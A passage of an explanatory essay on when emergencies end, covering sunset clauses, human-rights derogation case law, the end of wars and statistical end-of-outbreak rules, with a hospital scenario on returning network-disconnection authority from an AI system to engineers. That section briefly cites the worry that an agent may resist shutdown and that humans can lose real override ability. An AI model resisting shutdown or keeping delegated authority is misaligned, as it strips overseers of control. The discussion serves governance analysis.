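# Deciding when an emergency is over if the threat never fully ends

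## What it means for an emergency to end

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only while an emergency lasts. They allow officials to detain people, commandeer supplies or spend money without the approvals that the law ordinarily requires. A formal emergency declaration makes them available. In the United States, a presidential declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 unlocks more than 130 separate authorities, including the authority to shut down communications facilities, according to Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024). The usual defence of such powers is that they are temporary and that the ordinary rules return once the crisis passes.

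Some crises never fully end. Endemic diseases circulate year after year, hostile intrusions into computer networks never stop altogether, and nobody can say when the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be over. Lawyers have written far more about how emergencies start than about how they end. In *The Final Act*, Paddeu and Waibel (2020) asked how a court could date the end of the COVID-19 pandemic and found the ending of pandemics and emergencies "underexplored", which leaves people unsure of their legal position. In *Permanent Emergency*, a student editor's law journal comparison of several democracies, Johnson likewise argued that the drafters of constitutions settled who may declare an emergency and how, but then assumed that normal government would resume.

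### The hazard, the gap and the powers

"The emergency is over" can mean that the hazard has gone, that ordinary institutions can now cope with it, or that the special powers have lapsed. These can happen years apart and in any order.

The legal philosopher Tanguay-Renaud (2009), in *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies*, defines an emergency as a situation with a risk of significant harm and a need to act urgently to avert or reduce it. A hazard alone doesn't meet that definition, since a virus or a criminal gang can exist for decades without requiring urgent action. He adds that an emergency becomes public when it interferes with a government's performance of its role, so the condition of institutions matters as well as the size of the threat. Special powers exist to fill the gap between the response a hazard requires and what ordinary institutions can supply, such as hospitals at normal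 staffing and courts on normal procedure. Even if the hazard stays the same, that gap can open when a third of the nurses resign, or close when hospitals add wards or a vaccine becomes available.

With COVID-19, the hazard outlasted the acute crisis. The philosopher Troha (2022), writing at the end of that year in *Emergency Revisited*, accepted that the acute phase might be over but thought the virus, not human society, was still in control.

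Emergency powers can also outlast the hazard. Scheppele (2023), in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, reviewed the country studies of emergency rule that the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, prepared in the early 1980s. In 1962 the Colombian parliament made permanent all the temporary emergency decrees of 1949 to 1958. Greek governments used the emergency laws of 1946–1950 again in 1967, although a constitution written since then contradicted them. Her examples come from very different legal systems, so the pattern is not peculiar to one country, but they don't show how often it occurs.

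Emergency powers can remain in force after a declaration lapses. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, France declared a state of emergency for 12 days and then renewed it for about two years. Johnson recounts that just before it expired in 2017, Parliament wrote several of its measures into permanent law, including warrantless restrictions on movement and the forced closure of places of worship. Determining whether an emergency is over therefore requires checking each power separately.

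Emergency powers also don't have to begin and end together. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, which Tanguay-Renaud uses as an illustration, grades them by type of emergency. In a "war emergency", the federal government can make whatever orders it reasonably thinks necessary, but in a "public welfare emergency", such as a pandemic or an industrial accident, it can use only a limited list of measures. A legislature could use the same grading when ending an emergency and withdraw the broadest powers first.

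### Four kinds of end condition

An end condition is what must happen for an emergency, or the powers it made available, to stop. Drafters can use four basic kinds, and they often combine them.

The simplest way to mark the end of an emergency is to set a date. A sunset clause ends a power on a given day unless someone acts to extend it, as with France's original 12 days. Anyone can check a date, but people choose it before they know how the crisis will go. A formal renewal can also carry the power past its expiry, so a date guarantees only an occasion for deciding whether to extend it. Israel has been under a national state of emergency since 1948, and Johnson says its regular extensions have become routine.

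An end condition can also be a measured state of the world. The classic example is the US Supreme Court's *Ex parte Milligan* of 1866. During the Civil War, a Union general arrested Lambdin Milligan, an opponent of the war, in Indiana, and a military commission sentenced him to hang. The Court held that military rule may replace civilian justice only where war has actually closed the courts, and only until they reopen. Justice Davis wrote that continuing it after that is "a gross usurpation of power". Anyone can observe whether a court is sitting. Because Davis did not require the rebellion to be over, the test is also an early capacity condition, which is met once ordinary institutions can handle the threat at its current level, even if the threat continues.

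Four of the nine justices agreed that Milligan should go free but objected to the test. Chief Justice Chase wrote for them that courts might be open "and yet wholly incompetent to avert threatened danger", and that in a civil war some judges may side with the rebels. This is a serious objection to any capacity condition, because the sign people can observe (open courts) may be present when the capacity they care about (courts that can deal with the conspirators) is missing. Another weakness is that a condition can be met long before anyone enforces it. Indiana's courts had been open all along, so the condition for ending military trials was already met when Milligan was arrested in October 1864, but the justices did not enforce it until April 1866.

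A third option is to let a named body decide when the emergency ends. According to Johnson, Germany's Basic Law gives this power mainly to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Time limits also apply. People can weigh things that no formula anticipated, but they can also put the decision off. Ending an emergency carries a political risk that leaving it in place does not, since a politician who ends it a week too early will be blamed for whatever follows.

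Finally, a power can last until it has achieved a stated purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a worldwide halt on the most advanced AI development until the field reaches "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". Barnett and Scher think this could take decades of research. Unlike a date, a purpose keeps the restriction tied to its reason. But until somebody specifies what evidence would justify the confidence, people can honestly disagree about whether the same laboratory results mean the halt should end.

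A termination trigger is an end condition that is stated as a measurable fact and takes effect without a new political decision. The *Milligan* test was measurable, but it needed a lawsuit to take effect. A sunset clause takes effect automatically, but it does so on a set date regardless of the threat. "Justified confidence", as it stands, is neither measurable nor automatic.

### Why some threats have no last day

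A hurricane has a clear end. The wind drops, and forecasters and residents agree that it has dropped. Repairs may take years, but the need for urgent action fades as the flood water recedes. The storm also ends regardless of what the government does. Protective measures such as boarding up windows do not shorten it, so when the sky clears, nobody has to ask whether those measures are the reason.

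Cases of an endemic disease rise and fall without reaching zero, and the number that counts as normal depends on the place and the season. Paddeu and Waibel quote a textbook example by Bisen and Raghuvanshi (2013) of a town of 100,000 people where about 900 cases of gastrointestinal illness are expected in July and 130 in December. In that town, 1,400 cases in July would be an epidemic, while 150 in December would be ordinary endemic disease. If a disease has long been absent from an area, a single case may count as an epidemic.

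So an end condition such as "cases have returned to normal" is incomplete until someone specifies the baseline, and the baseline can change. If the town had 1,400 cases every July for five years, its statisticians would reasonably raise the expected figure, and their charts would no longer show an epidemic even though as many people were ill as before. If they kept the old figure, the emergency might never end.

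In network security the baseline moves faster, because attackers and defenders are both changing their tools. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the UK's AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, describes rapid progress by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on realistic attack scenarios, as well as ways defenders can use AI to harden their systems and detect threats. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute, dates the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September 2025. In March 2026, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* warned that systems able to automate months-long campaigns could be a matter of years away. This forecast is based on past trends and could be too early or too late. If it is roughly right, the intrusion rate from before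 an attack is a poor target for recovery, because the background rate will have risen for reasons unrelated to that attack.

The hardest problem is that successful containment looks the same as the absence of a threat. Low case numbers under strict rules may mean that the disease is fading, or only that the rules are working. A quiet week on a network may mean that the intruders have left, that the defences are stopping them, or that they are waiting. The problem is worst with AI risk. Knowledge of how to build a dangerous system survives any restriction on building one, and years without a catastrophe could mean either that a halt had worked perfectly or that the danger had been exaggerated from the start. Barnett and Scher's condition partly avoids this problem because it requires positive understanding and does not count accident-free years as proof, but nobody yet knows how to measure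 whether it has been met.

### Giving an AI system a decision, and taking it back

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to watch its computer networks for intruders. Normally the system can only recommend disconnecting a ward's network. A duty engineer makes the decision, usually after calling the ward, because disconnection also cuts doctors off from patient records and test results. One night ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, begins to spread between sites faster than the engineers can answer the alerts. The hospital board allows the AI system to disconnect networks without human approval for as long as the attack lasts.

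That permission is an AI delegation, meaning that it gives an AI system authority to make decisions that a person previously made or had to approve. Reversion is the return of that authority to those who held it before the emergency. In the hospitals, the system would go back to recommending and the engineer would go back to deciding. Reconnecting the wards is separate from reversion, because the staff could restore every network and still leave the AI system with the authority to disconnect them again.

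The nearest published case is a power grid described in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026). A defence system may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. People therefore approve the system's design and limits in advance rather than authorising each action. Yazdinejad and colleagues call the scenario stylised and stress that most real deployments remain under human oversight and fixed rules, and may not change safety-critical equipment unless a person agrees. They do, however, see a trend towards more autonomy.

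Their argument from speed makes it hard to justify ever returning authority to people. People will never act in milliseconds, so if slowness was the whole reason for handing the decision to the AI system, that reason is just as strong after the attack subsides. The attack changed whether waiting or disconnecting systems by mistake was more harmful to the hospitals. On a quiet day most alerts are likely to be false, so waiting ten minutes for an engineer does little harm and prevents needless disconnections. While ransomware is spreading, the wait can do more harm than the mistakes. Authority should go back to the engineers when waiting is again the less harmful option, which depends on how many real attacks are arriving and how many of them the engineers can handle. This is a test of capacity, like the test of whether Indiana's courts were open.

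Withdrawing permission from software looks manageable in principle. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as involving a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. A designer can limit that authority. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a digital credential that works like a sunset clause: it lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which "the delegation expires naturally". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a contractual version in which breaching the agreed terms can end the agent's legal authority and also cancel its technical credentials, including those of any sub-agents it has passed work to. It also cites legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that shutting an agent down may be costly where much depends on it, or impractical if the agent can resist.

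Reversion also changes only what happens afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility, the degree to which a task's effects can be undone, as a feature to weigh before delegating the task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill switches and rollbacks may fail against irreversible actions. An engineer can reconnect a hospital ward in minutes, but its doctors will still have gone hours without being able to see a scan.

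It also matters whether the person who gets the authority back can use it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the EU's AI Act as requiring that a human be able to override high-risk systems, not just be present. It cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI assistance came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. That figure may not carry over to network alerts, but an engineer who approves every recommendation after a month of watching the system act alone has regained authority in name only. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a more extreme loss of authority. It does not count temporary delegation as an existential danger, but it does count the permanent loss of the means to revise such arrangements.

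The hospital board wrote "for as long as the attack lasts" without specifying what would count as the end. It could have set a deadline of midnight on Friday, or chosen a rate of alerts that the duty engineers can handle themselves. It could also have reserved the decision for its own vote, or waited until investigators had expelled the intruder. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a 2023 report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommended similar precision at the start, with thresholds for authorising autonomous defence agents. The question for the end of an emergency is what fact should return the authority, and who should measure it.

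Who decides that an emergency is over matters as much as which fact the decision rests on. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) takes from administrative law the lesson that delegation should serve specific and limited purposes, and suggests that humans, or AI systems under close human instruction, should design things like critical risk thresholds. In the hospitals, the AI system's own sensors supply most of the evidence about whether the attack continues, and the wards it has disconnected will show no new intrusions because nothing can reach them. An engineer who relies on that evidence alone cannot tell whether the attack has been defeated or is only being blocked.

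## Legal arguments over whether a lasting threat can be an emergency

Human rights treaties allow governments to suspend some of their obligations in an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights both allow this only when a public emergency threatens "the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. Neither article sets a maximum length, so lawyers disagree about threats that persist for decades. If an emergency is temporary by definition, a government facing such a threat must eventually return to ordinary law, even though the danger is unchanged. If an emergency can last as long as the threat does, something other than the definition must limit the government's powers.

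### The case for temporariness

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, appears to take the first view. Its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) requires derogating measures to be "of an exceptional and temporary nature" and makes the return to normality a government's "predominant objective". Measures must be strictly necessary in their duration, area and scope, and a government must justify each one as well as the declaration of emergency itself. The Committee thinks ordinary powers to restrict movement and assembly will generally be enough in a natural disaster or a violent demonstration. Under the Siracusa Principles, guidelines on the Covenant that a group of jurists drew up in the 1980s, governments should likewise end a derogation in the shortest time required to overcome the emergency.

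These texts are less decisive than they look, because General Comment 29 uses the word "temporary" to describe the measures, not the threat. General Comment 5 of 1981 allowed measures to last only as long as the life of the nation was threatened, a condition that a government facing a forty-year threat could meet for forty years. General Comment 29 replaced it but did not explain how to tell when a temporary measure had lasted too long.

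In *Separating Normalcy from Emergency* (2011), the legal scholar Alan Greene argues that an emergency exists only when normal responses do not work, so people can recognise one only against a background of normality. Using emergency powers successfully removes the reason for having them, and a government that never gives them up has changed what counts as normal. Greene adds that harsh measures are tolerable only because people expect them to stop.

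Some lawyers argue that modern threats are inherently permanent. In his 2018 book *Permanent States of Emergency and the Rule of Law*, Greene replies that the nature of a threat depends on how the decision-maker subjectively assesses it, so courts should treat temporariness as a legal question. On this view, once a danger has become part of normal life, the government must deal with it under ordinary law.

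Ireland's history supports him up to a point. As Greene recounts, the emergency that Ireland declared when the Second World War broke out in 1939 stayed in force until 1976. The day after lifting it, the state declared another because of the violence in Northern Ireland, and that one lasted until 1995. The first emergency continued for three decades after the war ended, so the length of the threat cannot explain why it lasted so long. That explanation is more plausible for the second, since the violence continued for most of that time.

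### The European Court's answer

The leading authority on the other side is the European Court of Human Rights' 2009 judgment in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament let the government detain foreign nationals indefinitely without charge if it suspected them of international terrorism but could not deport them because they might face torture abroad. The government derogated from the right to liberty to do this. Three of the men were detained for about three years and three months.

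The detainees argued, among other things, that the emergency was not temporary and so did not qualify. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. Its case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, and its decisions on Northern Ireland showed that one could "continue for many years". The emergency's length might still matter when judges assessed whether the response was proportionate. The Court also noted that Parliament reviewed the British measures every year.

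The Court cited the Human Rights Committee's rule that *measures* must be temporary and replied that it had never required the *emergency* to be. This did not address that rule, since a threat may last thirty years while no single power used against it lasts nearly so long. The Court then said that the British measures were not invalid for failing to be temporary, but it gave little reason beyond their timing and the annual review. Its earlier cases may explain why, because the judges had formed their idea of an emergency from two very long conflicts. *Prolonged emergency and derogation of human rights* notes that for many years almost the only countries to use Article 15 were the United Kingdom, over Northern Ireland, and Turkey, over Kurdish separatism.

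Most of the detainees won anyway, because the detention power discriminated against foreign nationals. Some British citizens also posed a serious threat, but the government could not legally detain them in the same way. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had reached the same conclusion in December 2004. Neither court ended the detentions on the ground that the emergency had lasted too long.

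Parliament then replaced detention with control orders, a less intrusive measure that applied to citizens and foreigners alike. The government withdrew the derogation, and the last of the detainees in the case left custody in March 2005. Four months later, bombers attacked London. Britain had ended the emergency regime and stopped using its most extreme power while the threat of terrorism continued.

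### Defending a long emergency

The best defence of long emergencies is that the danger can remain just as serious over time. A bomb can kill as many people in the thirtieth year of a campaign as in the first, and the government still has a duty to protect them. In the European Court of Human Rights' view, Article 15 exists to protect people from future risks, so a state need not "wait for disaster to strike". Lord Walker, who dissented in the House of Lords, thought judges could be generous about what counts as an emergency because they would still examine whether the response was proportionate. Greene links this reasoning to the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, who argues that other people's security limits a person's liberty in a crisis, much as their reputations limit free speech in ordinary times.

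If proportionality works as intended, the government has to give up emergency measures one at a time as the danger falls and fewer of them remain proportionate, so nobody has to pick the last day of the emergency. This suits a threat that fades slowly. The government also doesn't have to give up a necessary power on an arbitrary date, or describe an old danger as a new one to keep that power.

But this only works if judges measure the danger, and they have a poor record of doing so. The European Court leaves governments a "wide margin of appreciation", meaning considerable room to decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. In 2011, Greene found only one declaration that the Convention's institutions had rejected, in a 1969 case against Greece. Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, whom he cites, attribute even that rejection to the Greek regime's undemocratic character.

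Two British cases show that the Court can reach different results on almost identical facts. In 1988 it held that the United Kingdom had violated terrorist suspects' rights in the way it detained them. The government responded by lodging a derogation, and in 1993 the Court upheld detention in the second case. Greene finds no factual change that would explain the different result.

The European Court of Human Rights assesses a threat primarily by what was known when the government derogated from the Convention, although it may consider later information. This is fair to ministers who had to act quickly, but it is a poor way to decide in the fifth year whether the emergency has ended, because that decision should rest on what ministers know by then.

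Greene wants judges to take the words "life of the nation" seriously, as Lord Hoffmann did in the House of Lords. He was the only one of the nine judges to hold that al-Qaeda did not threaten the nation's life, however many people it might kill, because it could not destroy Britain's institutions. His test would stop more threats from counting as emergencies, but it measures how severe a threat is, not how long it lasts. Lord Hoffmann accepted that the Irish Republican Army had posed such a threat, because it endangered the territorial integrity of the United Kingdom. The Northern Ireland conflict lasted about thirty years, so his test could have permitted a much longer derogation than the one of 2001, which it would have blocked.

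### Gross and the disappearing boundary

Oren Gross doubts that stricter judges could solve the problem. As Greene summarises his work, the traditional model of emergency powers relies on boundaries of place, people and time, such as the edge of a disaster zone, an enemy soldier's uniform and the point when the danger passes. Terrorism blurs these boundaries because terrorists attack ordinary streets, dress like civilians, and leave nobody sure when they have stopped. Governments then keep renewing their temporary powers until emergency rule becomes the usual way of governing.

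Gross proposes leaving the ordinary law unchanged and accepting that officials may sometimes break it in a grave crisis. They would do so openly, and the public would later approve of what they had done or punish them for it. This keeps exceptional powers out of the statute book. The approach suits a single desperate act much better than a power that officials use every day for years, because they can hardly keep asking the public to forgive the same breach.

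Greene thinks Gross gives up on the boundary too soon. In his view, it has blurred largely because governments declare emergencies over less serious threats and courts let them. He concedes that it is particularly difficult to tell when a terrorist threat is over. Better judges could stop a government from calling a minor threat an emergency, but they would still need some way to tell when a major threat had ended.

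### When a war is over

War is the closest legal parallel, since it also gives governments exceptional powers to detain and to use force. A war between states may end with a surrender or a treaty, but a conflict with an armed group often has neither. Lawyers have proposed that such a conflict ends when the parties reach a peace settlement, when the fighting falls below the level that made it an armed conflict, or only when there is no real risk that it will resume. *Indefinite War*, a 2017 Harvard Law School study by Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh, found the law on this unsettled. The choice of test can determine how long wartime powers last. A lull may quickly satisfy the second test, but under the third the conflict could legally continue for years, because an enemy that has stopped fighting may still intend to resume.

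Northern Ireland reached a settlement, the Belfast Agreement, in 1998. Greene treats this as the end of the conflict, even though some dissidents continued the violence with fewer resources. But the special provisions that Parliament introduced for Northern Ireland in 1973 did not lapse until July 2007, nine years after the agreement.

The conflict with al-Qaeda had no obvious settlement to wait for. In a 2012 speech, Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's general counsel, tried to define its end by something close to a capacity condition. He described a "tipping point" at which the United States and its allies had killed or captured so many of al-Qaeda's leaders and operatives that it could no longer launch a strategic attack on the United States. After that, the police and intelligence services would be mainly responsible for the remaining individuals.

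Jeh Johnson did not quantify the tipping point, though, so people could argue indefinitely about whether the group had reached it. The group could also change. Greene describes al-Qaeda as a loose network without central command, and it announced a successor within weeks of Osama bin Laden's death in 2011. Some critics prefer a fixed end date. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* reports their argument that sunset clauses in the 2001 and 2002 authorisations for military force might have made Congress debate whether the war on terror should continue. Members would have had to decide whether to renew the authorisations, although the end date itself would not have shown whether al-Qaeda was beaten.

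### Two ways to draft for a lasting threat

Drafters can write the end of an emergency into its definition without settling whether the threat is temporary. The Greek case supplies a usable starting point. In that case, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, held that a danger counts as exceptional only if normal measures are "plainly inadequate". Reapplying this entry test every six months to current facts would turn it into a capacity condition, which checks whether normal measures can now handle the threat. A threat could meet the condition in the first year and fail it in the sixth without shrinking, because normal measures had improved.

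The Miller Center essay warns that a narrow definition of an emergency may leave a president without the necessary powers in a real crisis, while a loose one invites overuse. But a law could set different tests for declaring an emergency and for extending it. Officials could act on a credible fear at first, then have to prove with new evidence that ordinary measures are still inadequate.

The alternative is to deal with a lasting threat through ordinary legislation. US presidents have renewed some emergencies for more than forty years. The Miller Center essay suggests that Congress may want the executive to have some of these powers whether or not there is an emergency. If so, Congress should remove the word "emergency" and grant them openly. To make Congress choose, the essay proposes that a declaration expire 60 days into the next session, which gives members time to ratify the measures,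 change them or let them lapse.

Greene (2020) has since made the strongest case against this kind of conversion. In *Derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights*, written during the first COVID-19 lockdowns, he argued that a declared emergency "quarantines" exceptional powers, because officials have to announce it and notify international bodies, and everyone knows that the powers are abnormal. When courts fit the same powers into ordinary law, he argued, they lower the ordinary standard of rights for everybody. His example is *Korematsu* (1944), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime detention of Americans of Japanese descent. Justice Jackson warned in dissent that the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later government to use. Johnson makes a similar complaint about France, where putting emergency measures into permanent law ended the emergency only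 in form.

This objection is convincing when a new law only relabels a power, but less so when the law also takes part of the power away. Britain has done both. Parliament repeatedly renewed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 until the Terrorism Act 2000 made the measures permanent, whereas the control orders of 2005 replaced indefinite detention with something milder. Before moving a power into ordinary law, a drafter can ask whether it would be lawful if nobody had ever declared an emergency. *Korematsu* suggests that judges may get this wrong during a war, so it is safer to ask once the urgency has passed. If the power would be lawful, it can go into an ordinary statute. Otherwise, it should lapse when ordinary measures can cope with the threat.

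## Statistical models of when an outbreak is over, and why they fail for persistent threats

Courts and treaty bodies have largely left the end of an emergency to judgement, but epidemiologists have tried to calculate it. Their best-known end condition is the World Health Organization's (WHO) rule for Ebola, under which an outbreak is over once 42 days pass without a new case. A rule like this, which ends an emergency after a fixed number of days without a new case or incident, is called a quiet-period rule. It suits a disease that can disappear from a country, but not a threat that keeps coming back.

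### The 42-day rule

Ebola's incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms, lasts at most 21 days, so anyone infected by the last known patient should fall ill within three weeks. WHO waits twice that long before declaring an outbreak over, in case health workers missed a case. WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014) adds that a country must look actively for cases throughout the 42 days, since some chains of transmission might otherwise go undetected.

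The rule worked as intended in Nigeria. An infected traveller from Liberia landed in Lagos on 20 July 2014 and died five days later, after starting a chain of transmission that infected 19 people and killed seven. WHO (2014) declared the outbreak over on 20 October.

The countdown to the end of an Ebola outbreak begins only when the last patient has tested negative twice or, if the patient died, after a safe burial. Kenya confirmed the last case of its 2026 outbreak on 19 October, but the final patient did not go home until November. According to allAfrica's *Kenya Begins Countdown Towards End of Ebola After Last Patient Discharged* (2026), the health minister said the country would be free of Ebola on 23 December, 65 days after the last case was confirmed, if no new case appeared.

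The main attraction of a fixed period is that the minister could name the end date six weeks in advance. Hospitals and airlines can plan for that date, and politicians have little room to move it. A fixed period is almost a termination trigger, though somebody still has to make the declaration.

### Calculating the chance of another case

In *Objective Determination of End of MERS Outbreak, South Korea, 2015*, Nishiura, Miyamatsu and Mizumoto (2016) objected that the rule of waiting twice the incubation period had no theoretical justification, either for using the incubation period or for doubling it. They proposed calculating the probability that at least one more case will appear, and declaring the outbreak over when that probability falls below 5 per cent.

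The calculation needs three inputs. R is the average number of people each patient infects. The dispersion, k, describes how evenly patients spread the disease. When k is small, a few patients cause most of the infections. F(x) is the share of infected patients who fall ill within x days after the person who infected them did.

Suppose patient i fell ill on day tᵢ and today is day t. Anyone whom that patient infected has a chance of F(t − tᵢ) of having fallen ill by now. If the patient infected y people, the chance that all of them have already fallen ill is F(t − tᵢ) multiplied by itself y times. Nobody knows y, so the modeller averages over every possible value, weighting each by its probability. Linton, Lovell-Read and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Epidemics End?*, a review of these methods, print the formula in this general form. If y follows a negative binomial distribution, a common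 choice for diseases that spread unevenly, the average simplifies. Multiplying the results for all the patients gives:

Chance of no further case = ∏ᵢ [1 + (R/k)(1 − F(t − tᵢ))]^(−k)

Take an invented outbreak of three patients, who fell ill on days 0, 7 and 14. Let R be 1 and k be 0.5, and suppose that half of linked cases appear within 7 days, 90 per cent within 14, 99 per cent within 21 and all of them within 28. On day 21 the patients have been ill for 21, 14 and 7 days, so the shares of their linked cases still to come are 1, 10 and 50 per cent. R/k is 2, which gives:

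1.02^(−0.5) × 1.2^(−0.5) × 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.99 × 0.91 × 0.71 ≈ 0.64

The chance of another case is 36 per cent. A week later it is about 10 per cent, and by day 35 it is 1 per cent. With a 5 per cent threshold, officials would declare the end of this outbreak two to three weeks after the last patient fell ill.

If R stays the same, uneven spread shortens the wait before an outbreak can be declared over. When a few people cause most infections, most patients infect nobody. If the three patients had all been equally infectious (a very large k), the chance of another case on day 21 would have been 46 per cent. Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, found the same effect in simulated Ebola outbreaks. Linton and colleagues state the opposite, but their own formula supports Djaafara's finding.

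MERS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, has a maximum incubation period of 14 days. Doctors in South Korea diagnosed the last case on 4 July 2015, so a rule requiring twice that period, 28 days, without a new case would have let officials declare the outbreak over on 2 August at the earliest. Nishiura and colleagues calculated that the chance of another case had fallen below 5 per cent by 21 July and reached 1 per cent by 23 July. Any threshold from 10 per cent down to 0.5 per cent would have put the end of the outbreak between 21 and 24 July.

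When the countdown started mattered far more. Djaafara and colleagues list South Korea among the places that counted from the last patient's recovery or death. The news report they cite, "South Korea finally MERS-free", appeared on 23 December 2015, five months after the calculated date.

In *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations*, Parag, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) call a fixed waiting period "time-triggered" and the calculation "event-triggered". The 42-day rule gives a different level of confidence for each outbreak, whereas the calculation adjusts the wait to keep confidence the same. When they simulated 1,000 Ebola epidemics with identical transmission rates, the time needed to reach 95 per cent confidence still differed widely, because chance has a large influence when few cases remain.

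The 95 per cent threshold is only a convention. *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* (Hart, Buckingham and colleagues, 2024) treats the decision as a balance between the benefits to society of lifting the measures and the risk that the disease returns. On that view, officials might reasonably demand more confidence for Ebola than for a milder disease, or less when the measures do serious harm.

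### Under-reporting and false endings

These calculations go wrong when health workers miss cases. Suppose a fourth person in the invented outbreak fell ill on day 21 and nobody recorded it. On day 28 officials would still calculate a 10 per cent chance of another case, but the true chance would be 36 per cent.

Parag and colleagues proved that if health workers miss cases at random, officials will always declare the end too early, whether the share of missed cases is constant or changes over time. Mistaking imported cases for local ones makes the disease appear to spread more easily than it does, so officials wait too long.

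During the West African epidemic of 2013–2016, WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola four times, and new cases followed the first three declarations. In *Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations*, Thompson, Morgan and Jalava asked how good surveillance must be for the 42-day rule to work. They ran 10,000 simulations of an outbreak in which some infected people report their illness and others stay hidden but are just as infectious. They then counted how often hidden infections remained once no reported patient was left.

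When health workers found every case, the outbreak was over after 42 days in more than 97 per cent of simulations. When they found 40 per cent of cases, the rate other researchers had estimated for Liberia, the figure fell to 84 per cent. At that rate, officials would have to wait 62 days to be 95 per cent confident that the outbreak was over, and 88 days to be 99 per cent confident. To reach 95 per cent at day 42, health workers would need to find 79 per cent of cases.

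Djaafara and colleagues were much more pessimistic. In most of their scenarios, confidence that the outbreak was over was below 46 per cent after 42 days. Much of the gap is probably because patients in their harsher scenarios can still infect others after doctors have found them. With moderate transmission (an R of 0.6), reaching 95 per cent confidence took about 72 days from the last patient's first symptoms if isolation was perfect, and about 107 days if there was no isolation. The results also depended heavily on R, which is hardest to estimate at the end of an outbreak, when there are few cases.

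One recommendation is to declare an Ebola outbreak over in two steps. Officials would make a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's symptoms began, then continue intensive surveillance for another 90 days before making it final. WHO's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015) had already announced a similar second period, with 90 days of heightened surveillance after the 42-day wait. Four earlier flare-ups support this caution. They came 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after declarations, so all would have fallen within the 90 days. A government could use the same two steps for emergency powers, giving up the powers at the first step and keeping only the monitoring until the second.

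An outbreak that has been declared over can restart even when no case was missed. Doctors have detected Ebola virus in survivors' semen up to 18 months after their symptoms began, so a survivor can occasionally restart transmission long after any practical waiting period. WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) declared Liberia's most recent outbreak over and warned that more flare-ups were likely.

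The calculation can also fail in small outbreaks that investigators have traced carefully. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* examined past outbreaks of Ebola in Likati, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Nipah virus in Bangladesh. Just before the second case appeared in each outbreak, the estimated chance that the outbreak was over was 96 per cent in Likati and 98 per cent in Bangladesh. Officials using a 95 per cent threshold would have declared both outbreaks over too soon. The second cases may have been bad luck, or the assumptions about how each disease spreads may have been wrong.

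Poor detection was also a concern in Congo's 2026 outbreak. Four months after Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, declared a continental emergency, its expert group warned against treating short-term declines as a lasting interruption of transmission. allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency* reports that about 60 per cent of recorded deaths still occurred in the community and that lists of patients' contacts had gaps. If health workers are finding many patients only after they die, 42 days without a reported case will be weaker evidence that the outbreak is over than it was in Nigeria.

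### Why persistent threats rarely go quiet

Even a perfect case count would not establish that a threat is over if cases keep arriving from elsewhere. Nishiura and colleagues defined the end of an outbreak as the end of continuing chains of transmission, and excluded new infections from abroad or from animals. Their calculation can therefore show that one outbreak is over, but not whether the disease will return.

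On 27 August 2026, WHO's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026) announced that Uganda had met the 42-day rule. The same day, *Four DRC Health Zones Mark 42 Days With No New Ebola Infections* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that only four of the 58 affected health zones in neighbouring Congo had done so. Kenya's first patient, confirmed that October, had travelled home from Congo through Uganda.

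Attacks on computer networks fit the formula even less well. A criminal group that breaks into a hospital's systems this week was not infected by the group that broke in last week, so there is no R to estimate, except for malicious software that spreads by itself. If unrelated attacks continue indefinitely at a steady average rate, the chance that no further attack will occur is zero, so the emergency would never end under any threshold, however generous.

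A quiet-period rule can still end it, because gaps occur by chance. Suppose incidents arrive independently at an average rate of λ per day, and the rule requires T quiet days. Every incident restarts the clock. After each restart, the chance of getting through T days without another incident is e^(−λT), so success takes e^(λT) attempts on average. Most attempts end early, and the average one lasts (1 − e^(−λT))/λ days. Multiplying the number of attempts by their average length gives:

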